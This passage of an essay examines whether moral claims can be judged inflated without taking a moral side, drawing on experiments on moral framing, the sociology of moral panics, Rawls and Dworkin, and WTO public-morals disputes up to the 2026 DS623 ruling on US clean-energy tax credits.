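Moral language may also affect the people who use it. In *Why Moral Advocacy Leads to Polarization and Proselytization*, Abeywickrama, Rhee and colleagues asked people to defend their own position on an issue in writing, using either moral or practical arguments. In the first of three studies, 255 Americans wrote about immigration. As one would expect, those assigned moral arguments used more language about values such as harm, fairness and loyalty, and more outraged language.

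The second study tested whether writing an argument changed the writer's own views. In it, 218 students at an Australian university gave their views on a proposal to limit thermostats to 20 degrees Celsius in winter, before and after they argued for or against it. On average, the views of students who argued morally did not become significantly more extreme than those of students who argued practically. Students who used more language of loyalty, authority and purity tended to move further in the direction they already favoured, but the link was weak (a correlation of 0.17) and did not reappear in the third study, of 115 Americans. In that study, people who had argued morally were more inclined to try to persuade others.

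So the evidence that moral advocates polarize themselves is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The studies also had no group that wrote neutrally or not at all, so they can't show whether moral arguments made people keener to persuade or practical arguments made them less keen. Everyone wrote in favour of a view they already held, so the studies don't test whether the vendor who invokes conscience as a pretext might come to believe his own speech.

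### Firmness and distortion

*The Problem with Morality* (Kovacheff, Schwartz and colleagues, 2018) reviews research on how morality biases thinking and divides groups, and argues that moral convictions can hold back social progress. But refusing to compromise, unlike bad reasoning, is not always a fault.

Suppose the program is so unfair that nobody should buy it, and a councillor refuses to accept it for two departments in exchange for a new library roof. Her refusal may prolong the dispute and leave the town without the roof, but it isn't necessarily a mistake, because a good roof doesn't make unfair treatment acceptable. Similarly, Kodapanakkal and colleagues note that a persuader who considers the new attitude morally correct may welcome its entrenchment, whereas someone who wants to bridge a divide would regret it.

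But being right about the moral question doesn't make every refusal to compromise right. If the councillor lacks the votes, and refusing the deal means that all twelve departments get the program, accepting it would protect more applicants. Opponents of slavery faced a harder choice of this kind. When Parliament abolished slavery in most of the British Empire in 1833, it granted the owners £20 million in compensation and required most of the people it freed to keep working for them for years as "apprentices". Two people who thought slavery an absolute wrong and agreed on the facts could still disagree about the act, one supporting it because it would end slavery sooner and the other opposing it because it paid the wrongdoers.

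Refusing to compromise is firmness, and whether it is justified depends on the moral stakes and on what refusing would achieve. Distortion is a fault in reasoning that people on both sides of the moral question could recognize. The clearest example is believing something false because it fits a moral verdict. If a councillor raises her estimate of a program's cost from £200,000 to £300,000 because she has come to think the program is unfair, she has made an error on any moral view, since what the program costs doesn't depend on whether it is fair.

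The compromise studies therefore show that people held firm, but not whether they were justified in doing so. The rise in moral conviction isn't clearly a distortion either, since people may have accurately reported what their new position rested on. The same could be true of the Zwarte Piet experiments by D'Amore and colleagues, in which people became more convinced after reading that activists planned intimidation. If participants took those plans as a reason to think a black-faced figure is acceptable, they reasoned badly, since the plans have no bearing on whether it is. But they may have meant only that keeping the figure now felt like standing up to bullies.

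### When facts follow the verdict

The best-known evidence of distortion comes from Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto's *What Dilemma? Moral Evaluation Shapes Factual Belief* (2013). They asked people how wrong certain acts were regardless of their consequences, and what consequences they expected the acts to have. The more immoral people thought an act was, the less good and the more harm they expected it to do. This was true of imaginary dilemmas and of real issues such as capital punishment. On the real issues, the link was stronger among people with stronger moral conviction.

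People's beliefs about consequences could instead have shaped their moral judgments. Someone who believes that executions don't deter murder may come to think they are wrong for that reason, and then forget to set consequences aside when researchers ask them to. So Liu and Ditto ran an experiment in which people read one of two essays, arguing that capital punishment is either inherently moral or inherently immoral. Neither essay contained information about costs or benefits, but reading them changed people's beliefs about these.

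The essays argued only about inherent morality. Nothing in them bore on the factual question, so a reader whose belief moved closer to the truth was lucky. One could defend the readers by saying that a thoughtful person's moral opinion is some evidence about the facts, because she may have looked into them, but this defense seems weak for essays that argued only about morality.

This kind of distortion can affect the moral question itself, because whether the program is less fair than the clerks depends on how many qualified women the clerks reject. A councillor who already condemns the program may assume that the clerks are fairer, then use that assumption as a moral argument against the program, which makes her reasoning circular. Supporters can make the same mistake by assuming that the clerks are less fair.

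Resistance to evidence is harder to classify. Ryan found that people with moral conviction were particularly resistant to information that challenged their views, and he connects this with thinking in terms of rules and obligations instead of harms and benefits. Suppose a woman believes that torture is wrong whatever it achieves. She is being consistent if she accepts good evidence that torture sometimes yields useful information and still opposes it, but she distorts the facts if she decides the evidence must be bad because torture is wrong. To distinguish these cases, survey researchers would have to ask her whether she now thinks torture works, as well as whether she still opposes it.

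Kodapanakkal and colleagues' experiments can't show whether moral framing distorts people's judgment of hiring algorithms. Both the moral and the nonmoral message made people think the technology was riskier, which they could reasonably conclude from either. The researchers asked participants how much they had thought about the financial cost, not how high they believed it was, so the study could not have detected whether the moral message made them overestimate it.

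### Does the procedure matter?

Moral certainty may also make people care less about how a decision is made. In *When Due Process Is of No Consequence* (2001), Linda Skitka and David Houston described a murder defendant who was either executed after a full trial or killed by a vigilante before trial. When participants believed he was clearly guilty, they judged his death about as fair either way. The trial mattered more to them when his guilt was in doubt.

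Many people would call this a serious moral mistake, because the vigilante had no right to kill anyone and a community that tolerates such killings endangers innocent people too. But someone who thinks an outcome is fair if murderers get what they deserve could disagree, arguing that a trial is valuable for finding out who is guilty and that participants in the study already knew. So the result shows that participants were indifferent to procedure, but not that their beliefs were distorted.

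Outside an experiment, however, people aren't told for certain who is guilty. The crowds in Mexico City that beat suspected thieves rely on what they saw or heard, and a trial could show that they had the wrong man. If strong moral conviction makes people surer of the facts than the evidence allows, as Liu and Ditto's results suggest it might, they could dismiss the procedure that would have corrected them. Similarly, the council member who is certain that the program is unjust may see an independent audit as a delaying tactic. Sometimes it is, but if the clerks' figures are still missing, she needs the audit as much as her opponents do.

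### An experiment that varies the stakes

None of these studies varied whether the moral stakes were real. Kodapanakkal and colleagues gave some people a message about bias, but never compared an algorithm that was less fair than the alternative with one that was fairer. Their results show that moral messages persuade people, but not whether they help people oppose the right programs.

An experimenter could find out by varying the message and the facts separately. Every participant would learn that the program rejects 60 of every 100 qualified women and 50 of every 100 equally qualified men. Half would learn that the clerks reject 51 of the women, and half that they reject 65. The clerks' rejection rate for men, 50 of every 100, and the price would be the same in both versions. Participants would then read a neutral, practical or moral message against the program. The messages would describe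 the same facts in different ways and add no new ones, so any difference in responses between messages would come from the framing.

The table gives invented results for the share of participants who would buy the program.

| Possible result | Clerks reject 51 women | Clerks reject 65 women |
|---|---|---|
| After the neutral message | 40% | 60% |
| After the moral message, if it sharpens judgment | 20% | 70% |
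| After the moral message, if it only adds pressure | 20% | 40% |
| After the moral message, if people stop using the figures | 15% | 15% |

If the moral message sharpens judgment, people will pay more attention to whether the program or the clerks are fairer, so more of them will buy the program when it is the fairer option, even though the message opposes it. If the message only adds pressure, it will reduce support by the same amount in both versions. In the last row, it leads people to reject the program whatever the clerks do. An experiment that included only the version with the fairer clerks would show a drop in support in all three cases, so it couldn't be used to distinguish them.

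The experimenter could test for distorted beliefs by asking participants to estimate the price and recall the clerks' figures, and paying them for accuracy. If people who read the moral message gave higher estimates, or remembered the clerks as fairer than they were, their verdict would have distorted their beliefs about the facts. She could also offer a compromise, such as buying the program for two departments. If the moral message made people reject the compromise only when the clerks were fairer, their firmness would at least depend on the moral reason, but not if they rejected it just as often when the program was fairer.

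Suppose the moral message changed the effect of the clerks' figures on support by 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of the smaller effects on moral conviction. To have an 80% chance of detecting that change, she would need about 4,700 participants, or roughly 800 for each combination of message and figures.

This design assumes that a larger gap between the rejection rates for women and men counts against an option. The experimenter could avoid imposing that view by asking participants a week earlier whether they accept it, then analysing those who do as a separate group. Anyone in that group who ignored the clerks' figures after reading the moral message would be failing by their own standard. But as with the earlier test of an AI debater, the results would not show whether the view is right.

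## Whether the distinction can be drawn without taking a moral side

The proposed experiment with two sets of clerks' figures could hold people to a principle they had accepted a week earlier. A council chair usually can't do that, because councillors who disagree about the program may disagree about the principle as well. A short argument suggests that she cannot identify inflated moral claims without joining the quarrel:

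1. To call a moral claim inflated, one must know how large the moral stakes are.
2. Knowing how large they are requires ethical judgment.
3. That judgment is what the parties dispute.
4. A neutral party cannot rely on a judgment that the parties dispute.
5. So no neutral party can say that a moral claim is inflated.

"Neutral" here means taking no side in the parties' moral dispute. Calling a claim inflated requires knowing the moral stakes, which are what the parties dispute, so anyone who does so while claiming to be neutral is assuming the point at issue. The same is true of calling a claim accurate.

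### Testing the premises

You can tell that someone has overstated the stakes without knowing how large they are, just as you can know that a man doesn't weigh 900 pounds without knowing what he weighs. Suppose a speaker says that the program rejects ten more qualified women in every hundred than the clerks do, and calls this a grave injustice because of the number of women it affects. If the true difference is two, she has overstated the stakes by her own standard, and the chair can say so without deciding how bad a rejection is. Courts and trade tribunals hold governments to their own principles in a similar way. But this works only if the speaker commits herself to a figure or a principle, and the vendor's remark about conscience contains neither.

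Knowing the size of the stakes takes ethical judgment, since a table of rejection rates can't show that unequal chances matter. But the stakes also depend on what the program and the clerks actually do. And some ethical judgments are so ordinary that nobody notices them. A doctor who treats a broken leg before a bruise has judged the broken leg to be worse, but even the patient with the bruise wouldn't think she had taken a moral side.

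Sometimes the councillors share the ethical principle and differ only over the statistician's sample. At other times they disagree about ethics, for instance about whether a gap that nobody intended wrongs anyone. However, anyone can make an ethical judgment disputed by disputing it. If one councillor announces that women have no business working at the town hall, hardly anyone would say that the chair must stop relying on the principle of equal chances. But a rule about whose disagreement counts would need its own moral defence.

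The fourth premise follows from what "neutral" means. People could reply that they need only an impartial chair, not a neutral one. An impartial chair favours neither party and would decide the same way if they swapped places, but she still applies some view of what counts as cruelty or negligence. Impartiality seems reasonable to want from a chair. However, settling for it gives up on neutrality, and a councillor who loses can still complain that the chair assumed what he denies.

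### Moral panics

Sociologists have worked on a similar problem for half a century. Stanley Cohen's *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972) studied the alarm over Mods and Rockers, two groups of young people who caused disturbances at English seaside resorts in the 1960s. He used "moral panic" for episodes in which the press, politicians and clergy treat some group or condition as a threat to society's values. Calling a reaction a panic, like calling a speech moralistic, implies that people made too much of something.

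The standard textbook, by Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda (1994), gives moral panics five features, which Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, summarizes:

- **Concern:** some reported conduct or event makes people anxious.
- **Hostility:** people portray those responsible as "folk devils".
- **Consensus:** the negative reaction is broad and unified.
- **Disproportionality:** people exaggerate the extent of the conduct or the threat it poses.
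- **Volatility:** the reaction appears suddenly and can fade as quickly.

A researcher could use opinion polls and newspaper archives to check for concern, hostility, consensus and volatility, whatever she thought of the conduct. But a justified outcry against a real evil could also have all four. Only disproportionality distinguishes a panic from such an outcry, so the dispute about the concept has mostly been about whether anyone can measure disproportionality.

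In 1978, Stuart Hall and his colleagues described British alarm about street robbery as a moral panic, partly because official statistics did not show the problem getting dramatically worse. In *Mugging as a Moral Panic* (1995, first published in 1986), Waddington argues that they confused the rate at which crime was growing with the amount by which it grew. In an invented example, if robberies rise from 1,000 to 1,500 and then to 2,100, growth slows from 50% to 40%, but the second increase is larger by 100 robberies. Waddington concludes that the evidence supported the opposite of what Hall's group claimed.

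His other, more fundamental objection is that Hall's group had no criterion for how much concern would have been proportionate, and therefore no way to distinguish a panic from a sober appraisal. Waddington says this makes the label "no more than a value judgment". People on either side of the argument about robbery can redo the arithmetic in his first objection and agree on the result, but agreeing wouldn't settle how worried they should be about 2,100 robberies.

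### LSD in the 1960s

Cornwell and Linders argued in 2002 that disproportionality was so hard to define and measure that it was nearly useless to researchers. But they also maintained that the American reaction to LSD in the 1960s was proportionate to the threat. Goode (2008), in *Moral panics and disproportionality*, answers that these claims contradict each other, because if nobody can compare concern with threat, nobody can find them proportionate. He is right, but the contradiction doesn't show which claim is false, so he also needs evidence that the reaction to LSD was excessive.

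His best evidence is a set of false stories. The media reported that LSD damaged users' chromosomes and that six young men who had taken it stared at the sun until they went blind. The chromosome story came from a 1967 study in *Science*. Another team refuted it in detail in 1971, but the media paid far less attention to the refutation. The governor of Pennsylvania announced in 1968 that a state official had made up the story about the blinded men.

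These stories are false whatever one's moral view, so someone who thinks intoxication is a sin can correct them as readily as someone who thinks it harmless. The same is true of some cruder comparisons. In 1966 the chair of a New Jersey drug commission called LSD the greatest threat facing the country and "more dangerous than the Vietnam war". If he meant deaths, he was far off, because the war killed more than 6,000 Americans that year.

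Goode also compares LSD with alcohol, which can cause delusions and harm unborn children but provoked far less outrage. The mismatch suggests that at least one reaction was wrong, but it doesn't show which. A temperance campaigner could say that Americans were about as alarmed by LSD as they should have been and much too relaxed about alcohol.

Another problem is that Goode measures the concern about LSD only against the drug's *physical* threat. He calls the episode a panic because the concern was out of proportion to that threat, yet he reports that most commentators at the time saw a threat to middle-class morality and the work ethic. A father who feared that his son would give up work and family for chemical visions wasn't relying on mistaken claims about chromosome damage. Goode can answer that few users believed the talk of cosmic revelation, and that the predicted mass conversion never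 came. This is a good answer to the father's prediction, but the father also thought that such a life would be a bad one, and counting only physical harm leaves out that judgment without arguing against it.

### Where measurement stops

Hamilton's *Moral panic revisited* adopts four signs of disproportion that Goode and Ben-Yehuda proposed in reply to Waddington. The signs are grossly exaggerated figures, invented figures, much less attention to an equally harmful condition, and a rise in attention without a rise in the threat. Anyone with the records can test for exaggeration or invention, but testing for the other two signs depends on further choices.

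A researcher who says that attention rose while the threat did not must choose a starting date. Garland describes the alarm in early 2007 over a series of fatal shootings in South London. Murders in Britain had fallen over the previous year but risen over the previous two decades, so the alarm could look excessive or overdue depending on the starting date. A researcher who says that two conditions are equally harmful must compare their harms. This is simple if both kill people, but not if one kills a few people and the other leaves many afraid to go out.

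Averages can also mislead. Hamilton reports that the criminologist Jock Young, an early user of the phrase "moral panic", argued that overall crime rates hide much higher risks for some groups, and that other people may avoid being victims only because they take elaborate precautions. A fear that looks irrational next to the national average may be sensible on a particular street. But these are factual difficulties, which better data can reduce.

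Garland thinks the sociologists who developed the idea were telling respectable society both that nobody was getting hurt and that nobody was doing wrong. Evidence can count for or against the first claim, but he thinks differing judgments about the second are largely unavoidable. He also observes that every charge of excess depends on some idea of what a well-judged reaction would have been, and that researchers rarely state or defend theirs.

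Two of Garland's examples show the difference. Philip Jenkins, who had spent a decade arguing that various social menaces were overblown, set out to show the same about child pornography on the internet. He found far more of it than he expected, much of it worse, and wrote a book to raise the alarm. Evidence could change his mind about the size of the problem because he didn't doubt that the material was wrong. The response to the attacks of September 11, 2001, seemed to fit the model of a moral panic in most respects, but several leading researchers declined to call it one when a journalist asked them roughly six months after the attacks. This was partly because they were uncertain about further attacks, but Garland thinks their main reason was ethical, in that they did not want to play the sceptic in front of so much grief. Other writers applied the label within a few years.

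Researchers' sympathies may affect other cases too. David, Rohloff and colleagues suggest in *The Idea of Moral Panic* that some scholars hesitate to call the anger at bankers after 2008 a moral panic because they think the anger is justified. Cohen himself came to speak of "good" moral panics about matters such as torture and genocide, to which he thought people reacted too little. According to Hier (2002), scholars of moral regulation rejected the concept of moral panic because it seemed to imply that other people's reactions were irrational. *Grounding and Defending the Sociology of Moral Panic* replies that researchers can test for exaggeration empirically by comparing how people describe a threat with the actual conditions. This works when the facts are exaggerated, but not when a campaigner has the facts right and, in the researcher's opinion, cares too much about them.

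### Checking only the facts

The chair could make it her rule to correct the factual claims and leave the rest to the councillors. She would catch the moral claims that rest on false figures, which may be a large share of the inflated ones. But she should not overstate what a correction proves. Showing that LSD did not blind six men refutes one argument against the drug without establishing anything about its other effects.

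The chair can also use facts to make a disagreement about weight more precise. Suppose 400 qualified women apply each year, and the clerks reject 51% of them while the program would reject 60%, or 36 more women a year. If keeping the clerks costs £36,000 a year more, the council would be paying £1,000 for each rejection it avoids. The chair can put this figure to everyone without taking a view on it. A speaker who calls the program an outrage but wouldn't spend £1,000 to spare a woman an unfair rejection may realize that she overstated her opinion. But someone who believes that no saving can make up for unfair treatment will refuse to name a price, and the chair would be taking sides against her by insisting on one.

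Factual findings can also depend on moral judgments. Suppose the statistician counts "qualified" women and defines qualification by years of unbroken employment. People who took time off to raise children will then count as less qualified, and the gap may shrink or disappear. Whether such breaks ought to count against an applicant is partly a question about fairness. It helps if the chair requires the statistician to state her definition and show how the gap changes under another one, but the data can't establish which definition is right.

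### What reasonable people would recognize

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls argued that citizens with deeply different religions and philosophies should justify laws on constitutional essentials and basic justice by giving reasons that others could reasonably accept as free and equal citizens. He meant this standard, which he called public reason, for political justification, not for judging how much something matters. The chair could adapt it by counting a moral stake as real if people with a wide range of reasonable moral views would recognize it.

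The statistician's principle that a town should give equally qualified applicants equal chances would do well on this test, because utilitarians, Catholics and followers of Kant can all accept it for different reasons. An objection that machines must not judge beings made in God's image would fail unless someone could restate it for people who don't believe in God. The vendor's claim that only people without a conscience could support the program would also fail, because reasonable people could support it. The test is less useful for judging how strong a reason is, since people who all recognize a reason may still disagree about its strength. Rawls accepted that public reason often leaves more than one reasonable answer.

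A more serious objection is that a consensus standard would have rejected the early abolitionists. Suppose a British official in 1770 had asked which moral concerns educated and influential people shared. Most of them tolerated slavery, and few condemned it outright. The official would have concluded that the Quakers who did condemn it were inflating a commercial question into a moral one.

Rawls's defenders would say that this misreads him, because he was not proposing to count everyone's opinion. A reasonable person, in his sense, is willing to offer others fair terms of cooperation and to treat them as free and equal. A merchant who wanted to own people was not reasonable, so his disagreement would not have counted and the abolitionists would have passed Rawls's test. Rawls also thought the abolitionists' religious arguments were compatible with public reason if the abolitionists could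 reasonably believe that such arguments were needed to bring about a just society.

The defence gives the right answer about slavery, but the official would first have had to decide that Africans were among the people whom everyone must treat as free and equal, which was the main point in dispute. If he had stayed neutral and counted existing opinions, he would have reached the wrong answer. He could have reached the right one by screening out unreasonable opinions, but that would have meant taking the abolitionists' side.

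The distinction looks easier to draw in hindsight than it is at the time. Suppose a councillor says today that buying eggs from caged hens for school lunches is a grave wrong, and most of her colleagues think she is being absurd. Widely held moral views differ greatly on how much the suffering of hens matters. The chair can report that opinions differ without taking a side. But if she says that the councillor is overmoralizing, she repeats the official's reasoning, and she can't yet know whether she is also repeating his mistake.

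It would be safer to use the test only to support a concern, not to dismiss one. If people with different moral views all recognize a concern, that is some evidence that it is real, though weak evidence if they share a prejudice. If they don't recognize it, the chair has learned only that the speaker hasn't persuaded them yet.

### Judging only the manner

The chair could instead ignore the content of moral claims and regulate how people make them. She might forbid speakers to invent figures, hide relevant ones, or threaten to publish the names of those who vote yes. These rules express moral views about honesty and pressure, but people who disagree about the program can usually agree to them before they know whom the rules will hurt.

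Such rules are worth having because they protect the councillors, but they don't measure the stakes. The retired teacher who relied on an old report was mistaken without breaking any of them, and the vendor can use a true claim as a pretext. Some faults in how people argue also can't be judged separately from what they argue, since some theories of manipulation would require the chair to know how much guilt a vote deserves.

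Rules about tone can make the people with the most to lose the easiest to ignore. Suppose the chair asks everybody to speak calmly. The budget officer finds this easy, but a woman whom the program has turned down for four jobs in another town does not, and the chair may discount what she says because she is shouting. A ban on threats has this effect much less, since a person can be furious without threatening anyone.

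### Dworkin's objection

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1996), in *Objectivity and Truth*, argues against critics who think they can show that no moral opinion is objectively true without relying on any moral opinion themselves. He calls them "Archimedean", after Archimedes, who said that he could move the earth if he had somewhere to stand. According to Dworkin, their claim is itself a moral opinion. One person says abortion is wrong, another says it is permissible, and a third says there is no right answer. The third may seem to be staying out of the argument, but he is denying what both of the others believe, and he needs moral reasons for that just as they do for their positions.

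Someone who says that the council's choice of a hiring program is purely practical is claiming that no moral reason favours one option over another, though he may seem to be leaving morality out of it. The statistician denies that claim. Someone who says "You are making too much of this" is also making a claim about how much the issue matters. So a chair who rules moral objections out of order has not stayed neutral, even if she never uses a moral word.

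Dworkin's general thesis that people inevitably make moral claims when they mean only to describe what morality is is controversial, and Raff Donelson thinks it is probably wrong. Perhaps somebody can say something neutral about whether moral statements are the kind of thing that can be true, but the circularity argument doesn't depend on this. "This objection is inflated" ranks one consideration against others rather than offering a theory about the nature of morality, so it would be a moral claim even if Donelson is right.

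Dworkin also distinguishes being uncertain about a question from believing that it has no answer. The chair can therefore avoid taking a side by saying, "I don't know whether an unintended gap wrongs anyone." But the council has to vote, and if she ignores every moral reason she is unsure about, she treats those reasons as if they had no weight. The statistician could fairly ask her to defend that position.

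### What survives of the argument

The argument does not hold for all moral disputes. A neutral party can find that a figure is false, that the alternative has the same fault, or that a speaker has exaggerated by their own standard. A neutral party can also enforce rules of honesty that both sides accept. In many disputes this is enough to expose an inflated claim, because the parties never disagreed about the principle.

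The argument holds where the parties agree on the facts and still disagree about whether a moral reason applies or how much it weighs. Nobody can then call the moral claim exaggerated, or the question merely practical, without taking a side. The chair may still have to take a side. She can do so impartially by stating her principle and applying it equally to speakers she likes and dislikes, but she shouldn't present her decision as a ruling on style. If she tells the statistician to stop moralizing, she has decided that the gap doesn't matter much, and the statistician is entitled to ask her why.

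## How courts and trade tribunals test moral claims

Some laws give special treatment to people or governments that act on moral grounds. A judge applying such a law has to decide whether someone really has a moral ground, preferably without deciding whether it is a good one. Trade panels have tried to do this with governments, and American courts with young men who refused to fight.

### The public-morals exception

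Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) promise not to discriminate against each other's goods. Many of these promises are in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Article XX of GATT lists grounds on which a government may break them, and paragraph (a) covers measures "necessary to protect public morals". A country whose people think gambling is immoral could use this paragraph to ban imports of roulette wheels.

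If another member complains, a panel of trade specialists hears the case. The government must first show that it designed the measure to protect public morals, and then that the measure is necessary. Panels judge necessity by weighing the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributes to it and how much it restricts trade. They also ask whether a milder measure would have worked as well. Finally, the measure must satisfy the article's opening clause, known as the chapeau. This clause forbids a government to apply a measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail, or that amounts to "a disguised restriction on international trade". A government imposes a disguised restriction when it uses public morals as a pretext for protecting domestic industry.

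In a 2004 dispute over internet gambling, a panel defined public morals as the standards of right and wrong conduct that a community or nation maintains, and later panels adopted the definition. It uses morality in the descriptive sense, so a panel asks whether Europeans object to the way hunters kill seals, and can answer without deciding whether the hunt is wrong.

### The seal ban

In 2009 the European Union banned the sale of seal products because hunters often club or shoot seals in ways that cause great suffering. It exempted hunts by Inuit communities and hunts that protected fish stocks (Opinio Juris, *Morality Play at the WTO*, 2013). Canada and Norway complained to the WTO. *Animal Welfare, Public Morals and Trade* (Howse, Langille and Sykes, 2014) discusses the WTO panel's report of November 2013, which both countries appealed.

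Canada argued against the EU's ban on seal products by pointing out that the EU tolerated comparable suffering in slaughterhouses and deer hunts. The WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals from panels, answered in May 2014 that a government may respond differently to similar moral concerns. It accepted that the ban addressed a moral concern of the European public. According to Conconi and Voon (2015), it found the ban provisionally necessary to protect public morals but not justified under the opening clause of GATT Article XX.

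The problem was the exemptions, because nearly all seal products from Greenland qualified for the Inuit exemption and almost none from Canada and Norway did. Inuit hunts can also cause seals pain, and the EU couldn't explain how exempting them served the animals' welfare. The exemption's conditions were vague enough that products of hunts that were really commercial might have qualified. The EU had also done less to help Canadian Inuit use the exemption than to help Greenlanders.

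The moral concern could still be real despite these findings. The Inuit exemption also had a moral reason, since a ban on all seal products could ruin communities that depend on hunting. A government that cares about both seals and Inuit will write a more complicated law than one that cares only about seals. But the exemption had to match its reason, and protecting Inuit communities didn't justify favouring Greenland's Inuit over Canada's. In 2015 the EU kept the ban but dropped the exemption for protecting fish stocks and required exempt Inuit hunts to have regard to animal welfare.

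### Tariffs on Chinese goods

In 2018 the United States imposed extra tariffs on Chinese goods, first on about $34 billion of annual imports and then on about $200 billion more. When China complained, the United States invoked American standards of right and wrong. Allen & Overy's *WTO panel issues ruling on U.S. tariffs against China* (2020) lists norms against theft, extortion, hacking, economic espionage and anti-competitive behaviour among them. China replied that the tariffs addressed economic concerns and did not shield Americans from goods with offensive content.

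The panel agreed with the United States that a moral aim can have economic aspects, and that norms against theft and unfair competition could in principle count as public morals. That seems right, because burglary is wrong even when the shopkeeper who objects to it has an economic interest in stopping it.

The American defence failed because the United States didn't explain to the panel's satisfaction how the tariffs it had chosen helped to protect those norms. The longer list of goods included furniture, handbags and frozen fish. Taxing these goods doesn't obviously protect anyone from hackers, though it might put pressure on the Chinese government, as economic sanctions do. Importers could also ask for exclusions because a product was available only from China, which is a sensible commercial reason but unrelated to theft. *WTO Panel Rules Against U.S. Claim* (2021) notes that the panel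 reached its conclusion while allowing governments substantial deference.

### Tax credits for clean energy

The third dispute, WTO case DS623, concerned the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which gives tax credits to wind farms, solar plants and similar projects. A project could earn a bonus if all its structural steel and iron was American and enough of its manufactured components were too. The threshold for components started at 40% and was to rise to 55%. China complained in March 2024. The United States admitted that the bonus broke WTO rules and relied entirely on the public-morals exception.

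The United States claimed that norms against unfair competition, forced labour, theft and coercion were American public morals. It argued that China had violated all four in coming to dominate the clean-energy industry, and that the bonus would make Americans less dependent on Chinese products. In its report of 30 January 2026, the panel accepted that the norms against forced labour and theft were public morals, which China didn't dispute, but found that the United States had not established the other two. It then concluded that the bonus wasn't designed to protect public morals, so it didn't consider whether the bonus was necessary or satisfied the opening clause.

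Lawyers had disagreed about how closely a panel should examine this first step. Colombia once defended a tariff on textiles and shoes as a measure against money laundering, and the panel found that the tariff wasn't designed for that. The Appellate Body held in the WTO's *Colombia* (2016) that the panel had stopped too early, since the tariff was at least not incapable of combating money laundering. It then rejected the defence on the question of necessity. The DS623 panel examined the first step more closely. Galbraith and Wu (2026), in *The WTO's Reckoning with Clean Energy Incentives*, report that it made an "objective and independent assessment" of the measure's purpose, using its text, history and design. Under the more lenient approach, the bonus might have passed the first step, because buying less Chinese steel could mean buying less steel made partly with forced labour.

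The panel first examined the text of the Act and its regulations, which refer to economic and security concerns but not to public morals. According to Zhou (2026), in *Talk the Talk and Walk the Walk*, the panel called an explicit reference to morals pertinent but not essential. That is sensible, since tax laws seldom state their purpose.

*Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026) lists remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen and members of the Senate, who talked about energy security, supply chains and domestic manufacturing. The panel found no official who had presented the Act in moral terms, and the United States could find nobody who had mentioned the moral aim while Congress was passing the law. That absence is more telling than a few speeches about jobs, which would prove little because a politician who wants steelworkers' votes will mention jobs whatever else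 she cares about. Naidu expects that governments will now need a legislative record in moral terms to defend industrial policy this way. If so, their lawyers will presumably arrange for somebody to make moral speeches, and such speeches will be weaker evidence than they are now.

The panel also considered that a wind farm built with Chinese steel still received the ordinary credit and lost only the bonus. It concluded that the steel requirement "does not, and cannot, express any kind of moral disapprobation". As a general rule, this goes too far. A school district that pays more for eggs from uncaged hens is expressing disapproval of cages, even though it still buys some eggs from caged hens.

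But the American bonus rewarded local production regardless of how the goods were made. It excluded steel from Japan, Canada and the European Union, which the United States regarded as sharing its norms against theft and forced labour. When the panel asked, the United States confirmed that the bonus was about American content and wasn't meant to encourage production in allied countries. This seems the strongest evidence in the case, because no moral objection to Chinese conduct explains why a Canadian steelworks should lose the bonus. The rule for manufactured components was instead too permissive, since even at its strictest it let a project buy up to 45% of them from China.

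The United States already had a law that fits the moral concern much better. The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act of 2021 presumes that any goods from Xinjiang were made at least partly with forced labour, and bars them unless the importer shows otherwise. The US Trade Representative's *Closing Statement of the United States* (2025) cited this law, along with the Constitution and the Sherman Act of 1890, to show that the morals at issue were "deeply held and enduring". The law supports the claim that Americans object to forced labour, and also shows how Congress legislates when it acts on that objection.

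### The appeal

On the day of the ruling, USTR (2026) complained that the panel had ignored the harm caused by China's industrial policies, and called it "absurd" to question whether Americans care deeply about fair competition. On 23 February 2026 the United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case because the United States has blocked new appointments for years. It did so for the 95th time on 24 February, against a proposal from 130 WTO members (Kanth 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*), and has since done so for the 100th time (Law360, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*). The appeal keeps WTO members from adopting the report, so the panel's 1 October 2026 deadline for withdrawing the bonus passed without becoming binding.

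Joe Biden's officials made the law without claiming a moral purpose, and it was the Trump administration, which disliked the law, that pleaded the moral defence. Naidu quotes Todd Tucker of the Roosevelt Institute, who thinks that defences based on conserving resources or protecting life and health would have been more plausible. In Tucker's view, the Trump administration preferred to lose rather than argue for climate policies it was trying to destroy. If he is right, it is hard to say which administration's sincerity a tribunal should examine.

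Both governments have continued the dispute through new trade investigations. According to TRT Haber's *Çin, ABD'ye karşı "ticaret engeli" soruşturmasının süresini uzattı*, a Turkish news report, the United States opened two sets in March 2026. One concerns excess industrial capacity in 16 economies, and the other concerns the failure of 60 economies to keep out goods made with forced labour. This separates two complaints that the United States had combined in DS623. China opened its own investigation on 27 March into American practices that affect trade in green goods, and later extended it to 27 December.

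### Was that a moral ruling?

The panel refused to count norms against "unfair competition" and "coercion" as American public morals. If that refusal had been a decision about right and wrong, the panel would have done what a neutral judge is supposed to avoid.

The panel refused to count coercion because the United States had failed to explain what the norm covered. That wasn't a moral decision, since a panel can find an explanation missing whatever it thinks of coercion.

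*Questions and Responses in DS623 on Non-Market Policies* (2025) quotes the United States' argument that China competed unfairly in clean energy by setting production targets, directing investment and building far more factories than a market would support. As evidence that Americans regard this kind of conduct as wrong, the United States cited American law, which makes it a crime to monopolize trade or attempt to. The panel replied that the alleged conduct was broader than what American law forbids. The Sherman Act covers firms that try to monopolize a market, which doesn't show that Americans think it immoral for a government to subsidize solar panels. The panel's finding concerns what Americans believe, so someone who considers such subsidies outrageous could accept it.

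The panel also considered the United States' own conduct. China had submitted evidence of fossil fuel subsidies, executive orders on "dominance" in energy and artificial intelligence, and the CHIPS and Science Act, which aims to restore American leadership in semiconductors. The panel thought this cast doubt on whether Americans had any broad moral norm against "non-market" conduct. People sometimes break norms they believe in, so the conduct alone doesn't show that the norm is absent. But when a government announces its conduct with pride, that is some evidence that it sees nothing wrong with it.

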